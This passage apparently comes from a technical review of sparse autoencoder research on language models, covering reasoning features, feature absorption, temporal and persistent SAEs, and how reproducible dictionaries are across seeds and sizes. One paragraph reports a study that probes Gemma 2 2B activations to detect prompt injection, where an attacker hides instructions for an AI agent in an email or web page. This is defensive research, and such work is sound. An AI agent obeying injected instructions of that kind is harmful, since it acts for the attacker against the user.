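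They then tested whether a few words were enough to activate these features. For each feature, they found the tokens on which it fired most strongly and inserted some of them, typically three, into text without any reasoning. Depending on the configuration, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. This range, including the often-quoted 90%, includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and they classified each feature by its strongest effect among several ways of inserting the tokens. In the 14 configurations of the main experiment, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Many supposed reasoning features therefore respond to individual words, though some only slightly.

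For the features that did not respond to inserted tokens, the team used Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples. It proposed a pattern that the feature might detect and wrote texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning. It also reworded reasoning texts on which the feature had fired, keeping the argument. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half the maximum measured on the original examples. A reworded text counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The team analysed 248 features and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that introduce an explanation, such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

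This result uses a very strict definition of a genuine reasoning feature. The feature has to fire reliably on reasoning, stay silent on other texts that use the same phrases, and keep firing when the wording changes but the logic doesn't. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, and few detectors of any concept would pass such a test. Even the most reliable coffee feature would probably fail to fire on some description of coffee that avoids the usual words. The result shows that all 248 features have clear exceptions as reasoning detectors, but not how well they track reasoning in ordinary text. Running the same search on features for concrete concepts would show how much the result depends on the difficulty of the test.

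The definition also requires a single feature to represent reasoning. The researchers accept that information about reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one feature could combine a cue phrase with some aspect of reasoning. In a small steering test, they amplified three candidate features in Gemma 3 12B. None improved the model's accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks, and some lowered it considerably, but they don't treat steering as a reliable test of whether a feature represents reasoning.

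### Why sparsity favours a cue word

The same paper gives a mathematical reason to expect features for cue words. It assumes that reasoning text contributes two things to the activation vector, a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a part that varies from one text to the next:

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of the cue and a is its strength. The vector g is random, spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1, so b sets the strength of the variable part. The paper considers the code z that minimises

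‖h − Wz‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_k|)

where the columns of W are exactly the right directions, all at right angles to each other. In this case, the penalty reduces the size of every coefficient by λ/2 and sets any coefficient smaller than λ/2 to zero.

Suppose both parts have strength 1 and λ is 0.4, so the cutoff is 0.2. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8. If the variable part spreads over 100 directions, each of its coefficients is typically only about 0.1, so nearly all of them disappear. The theorem says that the average squared length of what survives is at most

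b² √(2/π) exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

In the example, u is 2 and the bound is 5.4% of the original squared length. With 400 directions, u is 4 and the bound is below 0.01%. The sparse code keeps most of the cue and almost none of the rest, even though the two were equally strong and the dictionary was perfect.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that the variable part spreads evenly. If some reasoning steps recur in a similar form, such as checking an answer, they may have their own stable directions, which a sparse code could keep. The researchers present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and it doesn't model how a dictionary learns its directions.

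### What makes a feature drop out

Researchers have proposed several broader causes for a feature not firing when it apparently should. The activation threshold always contributes, and there is direct evidence for feature absorption. A fixed limit on how many features can be active at once matters only in some dictionaries, and the case for interference as a main cause is weak.

A feature fires only when its weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so a small change in the sum can switch it on or off. If a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1, a drop in its sum from 1.1 to 0.9 changes its activation from 1.1 to 0. Someone who checks only which features are active will see this one disappear, even though the underlying vector has hardly changed. The near-zero sums in the adjective study are compatible with this explanation, but they range from just below the threshold to slightly negative, so not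 all of these features narrowly missed it. The threshold also doesn't explain why the sum changed.

A TopK dictionary has a fixed budget of k active features per token. If "shovel" already uses all k and adding "yellow" brings in a new feature, another has to drop out. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this with paraphrases in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They trained dictionaries of three sizes on GPT-2, each with three budgets, and measured how often an active feature stayed active when the wording changed but the meaning didn't. Rare features, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, stayed active at an average rate of 0.645 with a budget of 32, 0.591 with 64 and 0.497 with 128. Dictionary size made almost no difference.

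A larger budget leaves room for more features, but the additional places go to features with lower scores, and these scores lie closer together. The last feature to get a place was less than 0.01 ahead of the next one in 10% of cases with a budget of 32, and in 54% with a budget of 128. When scores are this close, a slight change in wording can alter their order. In the dictionary with the largest size and budget, the active features closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, while those farthest from it dropped out in 0.6%.

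Competition for places is only part of the explanation. These dictionaries also set negative scores to zero, and Huang and colleagues note that with a large budget, the last place often goes to a feature with a negative score. When that happens, there are places to spare, and a feature drops out because its own score has fallen to zero or below. Dictionaries with different budgets also learn different features, so the averages for different budgets don't cover the same features. The team added a training objective that keeps features that were active on the original text ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the average for rare features by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, with little effect on reconstruction.

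A fixed limit on how many features can fire at once can't explain the main results of the adjective study. The Gemma 3 dictionaries use JumpReLU, which has no such limit, and they still lost many of the noun's features.

**Interference** from a new concept can lower the reading of an unrelated one, just as a strong coffee concept hid a weak Korean-text concept in the three-direction example. The effect is typically much smaller in a large model. Two random directions in the 640-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 3 270M have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so a new concept with strength 10 would shift an unrelated feature's sum by about 0.4. That could silence a feature near its threshold but not a strongly active one. Related concepts overlap more, so interference may account for some of the losses. *Beyond a Bag of Features* considers interference unlikely to explain the number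 and pattern of the losses.

A general feature sometimes stays silent because a more specific one fires in its place, which is called **feature absorption**. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered this while studying how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letter of a word (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). One feature in layer 3 fired on most words that start with S, but not on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter. A different feature, which responds to forms of the word "short", fired instead.

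Chanin and colleagues checked that this second feature carried the missing information. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction for "starts with S" in the activations. The decoder direction of the "short" feature was weakly aligned with it, with a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the value for the general feature. But the "short" feature was about five times as active on "short" as the general feature was on other words starting with S, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. The effect disappeared when they removed the S component from the feature's direction and repeated the ablation.

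The sparsity penalty encourages this arrangement. Every occurrence of "short" also starts with S, so let the activation vector be d_S + d_short, two directions of length 1 at right angles. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs two active features, with an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. But it can also use a single feature in the combined direction

(d_S + d_short) / √2

with an activation of √2. Both options reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the second needs only one active feature, and its penalty is 1.41. For this to work, the general feature has to stay silent on "short". Chanin and colleagues observed the same outcome in a small experiment with four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE merged them in one feature and left a gap in the other.

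"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every dictionary it tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. The paper's measure probably misses many cases, because it counts only those in which the general feature is completely silent and one specific feature has a much larger effect than all others. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the first letter to another token.

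Absorption clearly explains why a feature can fail to fire on particular words. Its role in the losses caused by adjectives is less clear, since few dictionaries are likely to have a special feature for yellow shovels. *Beyond a Bag of Features* also argues that absorption can't be the main cause, because Matryoshka dictionaries, which are designed to reduce it, lost features much as other types did. But the study's Gemma 3 dictionaries were all Matryoshka, and the other types came from other models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Matryoshka training also reduces absorption without necessarily eliminating it.

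The model itself may also represent a noun differently after an adjective. If so, the feature is lost because of that change, and a better method of training the dictionary would not prevent it. The faded signals in the adjective study suggest this, but they could also result from a gap in what the dictionary detects.

### Does a feature have a meaning of its own?

Philosophers of language have long debated a similar question about words. Atomists think each word has its meaning independently of the others, while holists think a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) asks which view fits language models. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors in these models, which suggests holism. But sparse dictionaries seem to offer an alternative, in which the meaning of "king" combines features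 such as "royal", "masculine" and "leader".

Grindrod rejects one argument for the alternative, which is that features must be parts of the meaning because a dictionary rebuilds each activation vector by adding them up. Suppose someone prints each English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts every sheet into ten columns. Many of the strips will be identical, so one could reassemble all the words from a smaller set of strips. We could learn about the words' printed shapes from these strips, but nothing about their meanings. Being able to rebuild something from parts therefore doesn't show that the parts are meaningful. The readable labels of many features are better evidence, but Grindrod doubts that the features are basic enough to be the building blocks of word meaning.

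Grindrod uses the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained on their one-layer model to examine the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. Only four features contribute noticeably. They respond to forms of "grow", verbs ending in "-ing", words that predict a first-person pronoun, and verbs related to the body. The first already covers most of the word's meaning, so the others can't add much. Many features in larger dictionaries, such as those for sports injuries or pilot credentials, are also too specific to be basic units. Absorption can also mean that a feature for women's names really stands for women's names other than Lily.

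Grindrod therefore places features alongside words in a single network, where each item gets its meaning from its similarity to all the others. One difficulty is that between any two directions there is a third, so the network could have infinitely many features. Grindrod replies that most of these directions would mean nothing, since we don't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. This reply rests on intuition. Training a dictionary also produces a fixed list of directions, each with its own label, which Grindrod admits looks more like atomism than like such a network.

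Grindrod's holism concerns the similarity between directions, which is the same in every text, so it doesn't settle whether a feature's meaning depends on which other features are active. In one respect the meaning is independent of them, because a feature always adds the same direction to the reconstruction. But later layers process the whole vector nonlinearly, so the same addition can affect the output differently in different contexts.

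A set of active features also differs from a list of properties that a person might write down. *Beyond a Bag of Features* compared the features active on a category, such as "bird", with those active on its members. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but in most categories the overlap between the feature sets was almost unrelated to such judgements. The ordinary activation vectors did not match the judgements well either, so the mismatch may come more from the model than from the dictionary.

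Absorption is the clearest case of a feature that can't be interpreted without another. When the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on a word, the word may begin with a different letter, or it may be "short". To tell which, a researcher has to check whether the "short" feature is active.

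## Can a dictionary represent what persists across a text?

The topic, style and task of a text usually stay the same for many tokens. A recipe is as much about cooking at the word "the" as at "simmer". But a standard SAE encodes each token separately, and its loss doesn't reward a feature for staying active from one token to the next. Attention can still bring the topic into the vector for "the", but the SAE may use its few active features on the word itself. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, searched one layer of a public dictionary and found dozens of features for the word "the".

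The SAE loss adds up a separate error and penalty for each token. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time* that this implicitly assumes the codes of different tokens are independent and equally sparse. Real activations fit neither assumption. A combination of the vectors of the 500 preceding tokens reproduced up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector, whereas 500 random directions would capture only about 22% in Gemma 2 2B. The vectors also became more complex further into a text, which suggests that later tokens need more features. An SAE feature can still fire on many tokens in a row, but the loss doesn't specifically reward features that do.

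### How long a feature's signal lasts

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long a feature's signal stays in the residual stream after the feature fires. They project each token's vector x onto the decoder direction d of feature j, which gives the reading p_j(t) = d_j · x(t). The feature's persistence after τ tokens is

R_j(τ) = (E[p_j(t + τ) | f_j(t) > 0] − E[p_j(t)]) / (E[p_j(t) | f_j(t) > 0] − E[p_j(t)])

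E is the average over tokens, and the condition f_j(t) > 0 limits it to tokens t where the feature fires. Suppose the reading along a coffee direction averages 1 overall, but averages 5 when the coffee feature fires and falls to 2 after sixteen tokens. Then R(16) is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.25, so a quarter of the increase remains. R is 1 if the whole increase remains and 0 if the reading is back to average.

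The team applied this measure to BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. As a control, they built shuffled documents by joining sentences from different sources, which keeps each sentence intact but removes the common topic. Persistence fell roughly as τ^−0.32 in natural documents and as τ^−0.9 in shuffled ones. On these curves, between 1 and 64 tokens after the firing, the signal falls by a factor of about 4 in a natural document and about 40 in a shuffled one. The signal therefore depends on the whole document as well as on the sentence. But the measure doesn't show whether the model carries the signal forward from the first mention of coffee or picks it up again from later mentions.

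Past activations also helped slightly in reconstructing later vectors. Adding each feature's activation from the previous token, with a fitted weight, removed 0.4% to 0.9% of the reconstruction error, while activations from shuffled documents removed none. The gain may be small because attention has already put most of the useful context into the current vector. If so, the main problem is separating the lasting information from the rest, which researchers have tried to do in several ways.

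### Reserving features for slow information

Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE reserves 20% of its features for high-level information and trains them like the first group of a Matryoshka dictionary. An additional loss makes the group's code for a token resemble its code for the previous token. For text i in a batch, one half of this loss is

−log [exp s(z_t⁽ⁱ⁾, z_{t−1}⁽ⁱ⁾) / Σ_j exp s(z_t⁽ⁱ⁾, z_{t−1}⁽ʲ⁾)]

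where z is the code of the high-level group, s is the cosine similarity and the sum covers all texts in the batch. The comparison with other texts matters, because otherwise the SAE could satisfy the loss with a code that never changes. With two texts, a constant code has a similarity of 1 to both and a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A code with a similarity of 0.8 to its own neighbour and 0.1 to the other text has a loss of only 0.40.

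The Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, compared with 76% for BatchTopK. Bhalla and colleagues then trained linear probes on its features, using exam questions from many subjects. These probes were clearly better than probes on the standard dictionaries at identifying the subject and the question a token came from, and little or no worse at identifying parts of speech. When the team joined unrelated passages into one text, the most active features changed near the boundaries and stayed fairly steady within each passage. Steering with high-level features produced more coherent text, whereas strong steering with Matryoshka features often made the model repeat tokens.

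The method's main drawback is that researchers must decide in advance how many features belong to the slow, high-level group, and every feature must belong to either that group or the other. On Pythia-160M, enlarging the high-level group to half the dictionary improved the identification of questions but harmed that of parts of speech. The separation may also be unreliable. Bhalla and colleagues measured the largest jump in a feature's activation between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the vector, and found that the high-level group was smoother on Pythia-160M (0.09, against 0.17 for the rest). When Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAE on this model, the high-level group was less smooth than the rest (0.18, against 0.11). The two teams' results agreed on Gemma 2 2B.

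### Predicting the present from the past

Temporal Feature Analysis, which Lubana and colleagues developed, splits each vector into a part that is predictable from the context and a new part:

x_t = D z_pred,t + D z_new,t

An attention module compares the current token with earlier ones and combines the earlier tokens' codes into z_pred. An ordinary sparse encoder then describes what z_pred doesn't capture, and both parts use the same dictionary D. On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance, the same as BatchTopK.

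Lubana and colleagues separated the activations into slowly and quickly changing halves and measured how similar each code was to each half, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The predictable code scored 0.75 for the slow half and 0.18 for the fast one. The new code showed the opposite pattern, and standard SAEs scored about 0.35 for the slow half and 0.54 for the fast one. In 50 short stories written by GPT-5, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens belonged to the same event. This pattern was weak or absent in standard SAEs. Lubana and colleagues didn't run standard probes, so their results are hard to compare directly with those of the other methods.

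The tradeoff is that the predictable part of the code, which represents the context, isn't sparse. It has thousands of non-zero entries, so a researcher can't read it as a short list of active features. The team's examples of labelled features all come from the new part. Training can also fail. In Llama models, the new part often dominated and left the predictable part useless until the team changed the activation rule. In a deeper layer of Llama, the predictable part never became dominant.

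### Learning a decay rate for each feature

Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE has no predefined slow group. Its encoder produces a sparse activation a_t for each feature as usual, but the decoder reads a running state h_t instead:

h_t = λ h_{t−1} + (1 − λ) a_t

Each feature has its own λ between 0 and 0.999, which training adjusts to improve the reconstruction. Suppose a feature fires once, with an activation of 10, and then stays inactive.

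| Tokens since firing | State with λ = 0.9 | State with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.00009 |

With λ = 0.1, the state is nearly the same as the current activation. With λ = 0.9, it fades slowly but starts at only a tenth of the activation. The state gets close to 10 only if the feature keeps firing, reaching 4.1 after five active tokens in a row and 9.0 after 22. A slow feature therefore responds weakly to a single mention and strongly to a topic that keeps coming up.

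Most features were fast. In Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.13, and even the slowest 1% included features with a λ of about 0.4. In Gemma 2 2B, the slow features given as examples have a λ between 0.77 and 0.92, so their state halves in about three to eight tokens. The labels of these slow features include cosmology, ethnic conflict and alpine ecology, while typical fast features respond to a fixed string such as "all of".

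To test whether slow features track the topic, Luo and colleagues joined passages on different exam subjects and trained a linear probe to identify the current subject. The probe is scored the same way as in AxBench's detection test, so guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.80 with the slowest 1% of Gemma features, 0.83 with the whole dictionary and 0.56 with a random 1%. Since λ comes from reconstruction alone, it helps researchers find topic features without labelled data.

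A simpler method did better than the Persistent SAE when the probe could use every feature. Smoothing the activations of an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary with λ = 0.9 for all features raised its score from 0.79 to 0.91. But the smoothed dictionary explained at most 33% of the variance, even with a retrained decoder, and a random 1% of its features scored only 0.64. The Persistent SAE, by contrast, concentrates the topic in a few features while still reconstructing the activations well.

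The slow features were harder to label. Their label scores averaged 0.79 in Gemma, compared with 0.89 for fast features. This is partly because the team labelled the momentary activations rather than the state. Slow features fire relatively often on punctuation and conjunctions, where it is hard to tell the topic from the current token.

Luo and colleagues also trained the other methods with the same dictionary size, on about 500 million tokens. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B. In the second column, the decoder uses only the 20 entries that contribute most on each token.

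| Method | Variance explained | With 20 entries | Non-zero entries per token | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 73% | 72% | 20 | 76 million |
| Temporal SAE | 70% | 68% | 20 | 76 million |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 62% | 29% | 3,678 | 1.1 billion |
| Persistent SAE | 73% | 69% | 560 | 76 million |

The Persistent SAE also gives up sparsity in its state, although most of the state's 560 entries are small remainders of earlier activations, and the 20 largest account for most of its effect. Temporal Feature Analysis does much worse here than in its developers' own tests, where it matched BatchTopK. Those tests used twice as many training tokens, and this comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method, so better tuning may narrow the gap.

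Luo and colleagues tested slow features on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in an email or web page. They had Gemma 2 2B read records of agents' work and trained a probe at the end of the suspicious text, then applied it up to 350 tokens later. They used only failed attacks, so the probe couldn't rely on the agent's harmful actions. Fast features and standard SAEs gave the clearest signal at first but fell towards chance, while slow features retained more of the signal. The decaying state alone can hardly explain this, since with a λ of 0.92 almost nothing of it remains after 350 tokens. Many of the slow features probably fired again because the model's own activations still contained information about the injection.

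### Encoding a whole passage at once

Another option is to average the activation vectors over a passage and train the SAE on the averages. Averaging tends to cancel out the details of single words but keeps a topic or tone present throughout. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) did this for whole turns of a conversation in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. In one of their examples, a chatbot wrongly says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The standard SAE's top features were about digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged SAE's included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles. The team chose this example by hand to illustrate the contrast.

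Averaging discards information about individual tokens. When Der and colleagues used the turn-averaged SAE on single tokens, its squared error was 1.8 times the squared length of the vectors, which is worse than outputting all zeros. A nested version, trained on both averages and single tokens, largely avoided this problem. Its error on single tokens was 0.167, compared with 0.162 for a standard SAE.

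In September 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Beyond Token Scale*, compared such dictionaries with a Temporal SAE on Qwen3.5-9B. One of their dictionaries has to predict the average vector of a neighbouring passage, which favours information that the two passages share. They used its features to search for another passage from the same document that shared few words with the first. The right passage was among the top five results in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. In another test, they removed cue words such as "wait" and looked for reasoning in which the writer abandons one plan and tries another. A dictionary trained to reconstruct passage averages found 66% of these cases, while the Temporal SAE and BatchTopK each found under 5%. Making neighbouring tokens' codes similar apparently does not stop a dictionary from relying on cue words.

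### Features whose meaning changes with the text

Some features in ordinary dictionaries also stay active over long stretches of text, but what they seem to represent differs from one text to the next. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found such features in Gemma 2 2B among the dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Dense features often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair covers both ends of a single line. When the team removed the dense features' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, few new dense features appeared, which suggests that dense features reflect something in the model rather than an accident of training.

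In the middle layers, some pairs switch when the text moves from one subject to another. In one text, the first feature of a pair fired on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features fired on healthcare and on a press conference. Sun and colleagues call such features context-binding because they seem to attach to whatever the current text is about.

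To test this, the team had the model continue a text without steering, then with steering towards each feature of a pair. A language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the passages in that text that activated the first feature or to those that activated the second. For several pairs, steering reliably shifted the continuation towards the concept that the chosen feature had accompanied in that text. For the 11 pairs that did best, the judge classed only 2% to 5% of cases as unclear, compared with 53% to 80% when it used passages from other texts that activated the features.

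Part of that increase is unsurprising, since a continuation will usually resemble its own text more than a different one. The shifts in the expected direction are stronger evidence, because both sets of passages came from the same text. Even so, each pair might have one constant meaning that is hard to put into words, such as background information versus the latest development. Sun and colleagues can't rule this out, and they don't claim to have found how the model would attach a concept to a feature.

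If the features do work this way, a single label such as "casino facts" will be wrong for most texts, even though the feature's direction never changes. A better label would describe a role, such as "the first of the text's two main subjects", with the subject filled in for each text. Similarly, the word "she" has a stable meaning but refers to different people in different stories. The usual label scores would miss this because they are based on testing one description on excerpts from many unrelated texts. It would be fairer to write a label from the first half of a text and check whether it predicts where the feature fires in the second half.

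Short excerpts can also make a correct label look wrong when a feature reflects earlier text. Bhalla and colleagues noticed that some features kept firing in their joined passages after the subject changed to an unrelated one, perhaps because the model still had information about the previous subject. If a biology feature fires in the opening lines of a letter that follows a biology question, a judge who sees only the letter will count it as a mistake.

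## Do different dictionaries find the same features?

Suppose a researcher explains a chatbot's answer by pointing to an active coffee feature. A second dictionary for the same model might differ from the first in its random starting weights (the seed), its size or its training text. If the second dictionary has no coffee feature, the explanation may describe the first dictionary rather than the model. A feature that appears in only one dictionary is hard to treat as a basic part of the model. However, finding a feature again doesn't prove that the model uses it. For example, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives the same directions every time on the same data, but those directions aren't necessarily concepts.

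### Matching features

Features have no fixed order, so researchers usually match them across dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and many studies count at least 0.7 as a match. Random directions in a large model are almost never that close, but matched features can still point about 45 degrees apart.

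Researchers also need a rule for deciding which features to match. Suppose dictionary A has features for coffee and tea, dictionary B has features for drinks and breakfast, and the cosine similarities between them are as follows.

| | Drinks (B) | Breakfast (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee (A) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Tea (A) | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If we match each feature in A to its nearest neighbour, tea and coffee both match drinks, and both pass the threshold. If we instead choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, tea matches drinks and coffee matches breakfast (a total of 1.4 instead of 1.2), and only tea passes. In real dictionaries, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two rules produced nearly identical sets of matched features.

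The strictness of the criterion matters much more. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) pair the features twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They count a feature as shared only if both pairings choose the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of features that meet this criterion, along with two looser measures: the average cosine with the nearest feature and the share of features whose nearest neighbour passes 0.7. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, one of them trained on very little data. The encoder and decoder pairings chose the same partner for 67% of features, but only 2.2% also passed the 0.7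 threshold.

### Different random seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 features on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed. By the strict criterion, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

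Many of the unmatched features were easy to label. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on detection. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and apparently fired on fragments of words. A good label therefore doesn't mean that another training run would produce the same feature, although shared features did have better labels on average.

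The overlap between dictionaries depends on how they are trained. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell as they added features or raised the number active per token, and rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. This helps explain why Leask, Bussmann and colleagues could match 94% of features between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025).

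Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of the other runs or in almost none. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. They also repeated the measurement with other types of sparse autoencoder.

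| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The ReLU dictionary was the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst. Longer training helped at first, but in the main TopK setting the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

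The unstable features mattered less. Removing a random set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The team chose this ratio because unstable features fire less often. The labels of unstable features were also more superficial, with 39% mentioning a substring, compared with 11% for stable features. When the team trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply but many labels still scored well, so measuring stability can reveal a problem that label scores do not show.

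In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one dictionary occupied nearly the same region of the activation space as those of another. This could happen if many concepts lie in the same plane. One dictionary might cover the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. No direction in the first set has a cosine above 0.5 with any in the second, yet both cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data from 80 ordinary directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Features for the ordinary directions reappeared in almost every run, while those for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This shows that crowding many directions into one plane can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models.

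### Different dictionary sizes

A larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. Their dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one activated more on letters and another more on digits. The team saw no pattern in the third until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text.

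Features could also merge from one dictionary size to the next, so the splits did not form a neat tree. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would contain some ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of that set.

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only refine smaller ones. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. The reconstruction error falls if a feature adds missing information and rises if the smaller dictionary already covers it, because the reconstruction then includes the same content twice. They found features of both kinds. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest neighbour in a dictionary half the size had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had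 no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, and adding them lowered the error by almost 10%. So the smaller dictionary lacked some information and represented some too coarsely. A cosine similarity of 0.7 separated new features from overlapping ones in GPT-2, but 0.4 worked best for the Gemma Scope dictionaries. A standard threshold of 0.7 may therefore count some features as different even though they do much the same job.

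Other features in the larger dictionaries seemed to combine several smaller ones, as a "blue square" feature would combine "blue" and "square". Training for sparsity favors such combinations, as with "Korean legal text".

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-features and used about four for each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts may not capture everything that many features represent.

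Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tries to prevent such combinations during training. A meta-SAE learns alongside the main dictionary, whose loss includes an extra penalty:

λ × average of exp(−‖d − d̂‖² / σ²)

Here d is a feature's decoder direction, d̂ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and λ and σ² are settings. A direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds perfectly adds 1 to the average, and one with a squared error of σ² adds 0.37. Training therefore pushes features away from directions that the meta-SAE can rebuild from a few shared parts. In GPT-2 large, an ordinary dictionary had one feature for both senses of "too", while the penalised dictionary had separate features for the senses in "too hot" and "me too".

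The overall gains were small. Label scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but reconstruction error also rose, by 9.3%. A measure of how often features fire together fell by 7.5%, from 0.00227 to about 0.00210. However, Levinson also reports an average of 0.00215 for four other dictionaries trained without the penalty. If the measurements are comparable, the reduction against those four is only about 2%. These scores also don't measure whether separate training runs would produce the same features.

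### More training data

More training data might make dictionaries agree more closely. Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used three language models and four types of SAE. With 25 million tokens, reconstructions usually preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. Label scores and several other measures showed no consistent trend as the amount of data increased.

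The features took much longer to settle than the functional scores. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that matched the reference by the strict criterion rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 16.9% with 25 million and 28.9% with 50 million. For a ReLU dictionary, it rose from 28% with 5 million tokens to 47% with 50 million. A team that stopped training once its functional scores levelled off would have many features that further training would change.

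Even two dictionaries trained on all 500 million tokens would probably not match completely, so 100% is the wrong benchmark for these figures. But the overlap might be even lower if the two dictionaries had started from different random weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matching features have the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both had started from the same weights.

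### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there may be one correct set of features after all, and that larger dictionaries recover more of it. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. Their postulate is that a model's vector for any text x is exactly

f(x) = z₁(x) a₁ + z₂(x) a₂ + … + z_M(x) a_M

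where the directions a₁ to a_M are the same for all texts. The strengths z are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero for any one text. The directions must also be "well-behaved", which means that no combination of up to 2K of them comes close to cancelling out. This guarantees that a vector has only one description with K or fewer directions. If it had two, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2K directions that cancels out.

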